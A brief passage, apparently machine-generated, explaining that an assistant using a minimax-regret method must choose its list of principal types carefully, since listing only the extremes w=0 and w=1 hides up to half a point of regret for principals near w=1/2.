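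The assistant also has to choose the finite list of possibilities carefully. If it listed only the two extreme kinds of supplier customer, $w=0$ and $w=1$, the method would select A and B and calculate a max regret of zero, even though principals near $w=1/2$ would lose up to half a point by not getting C.
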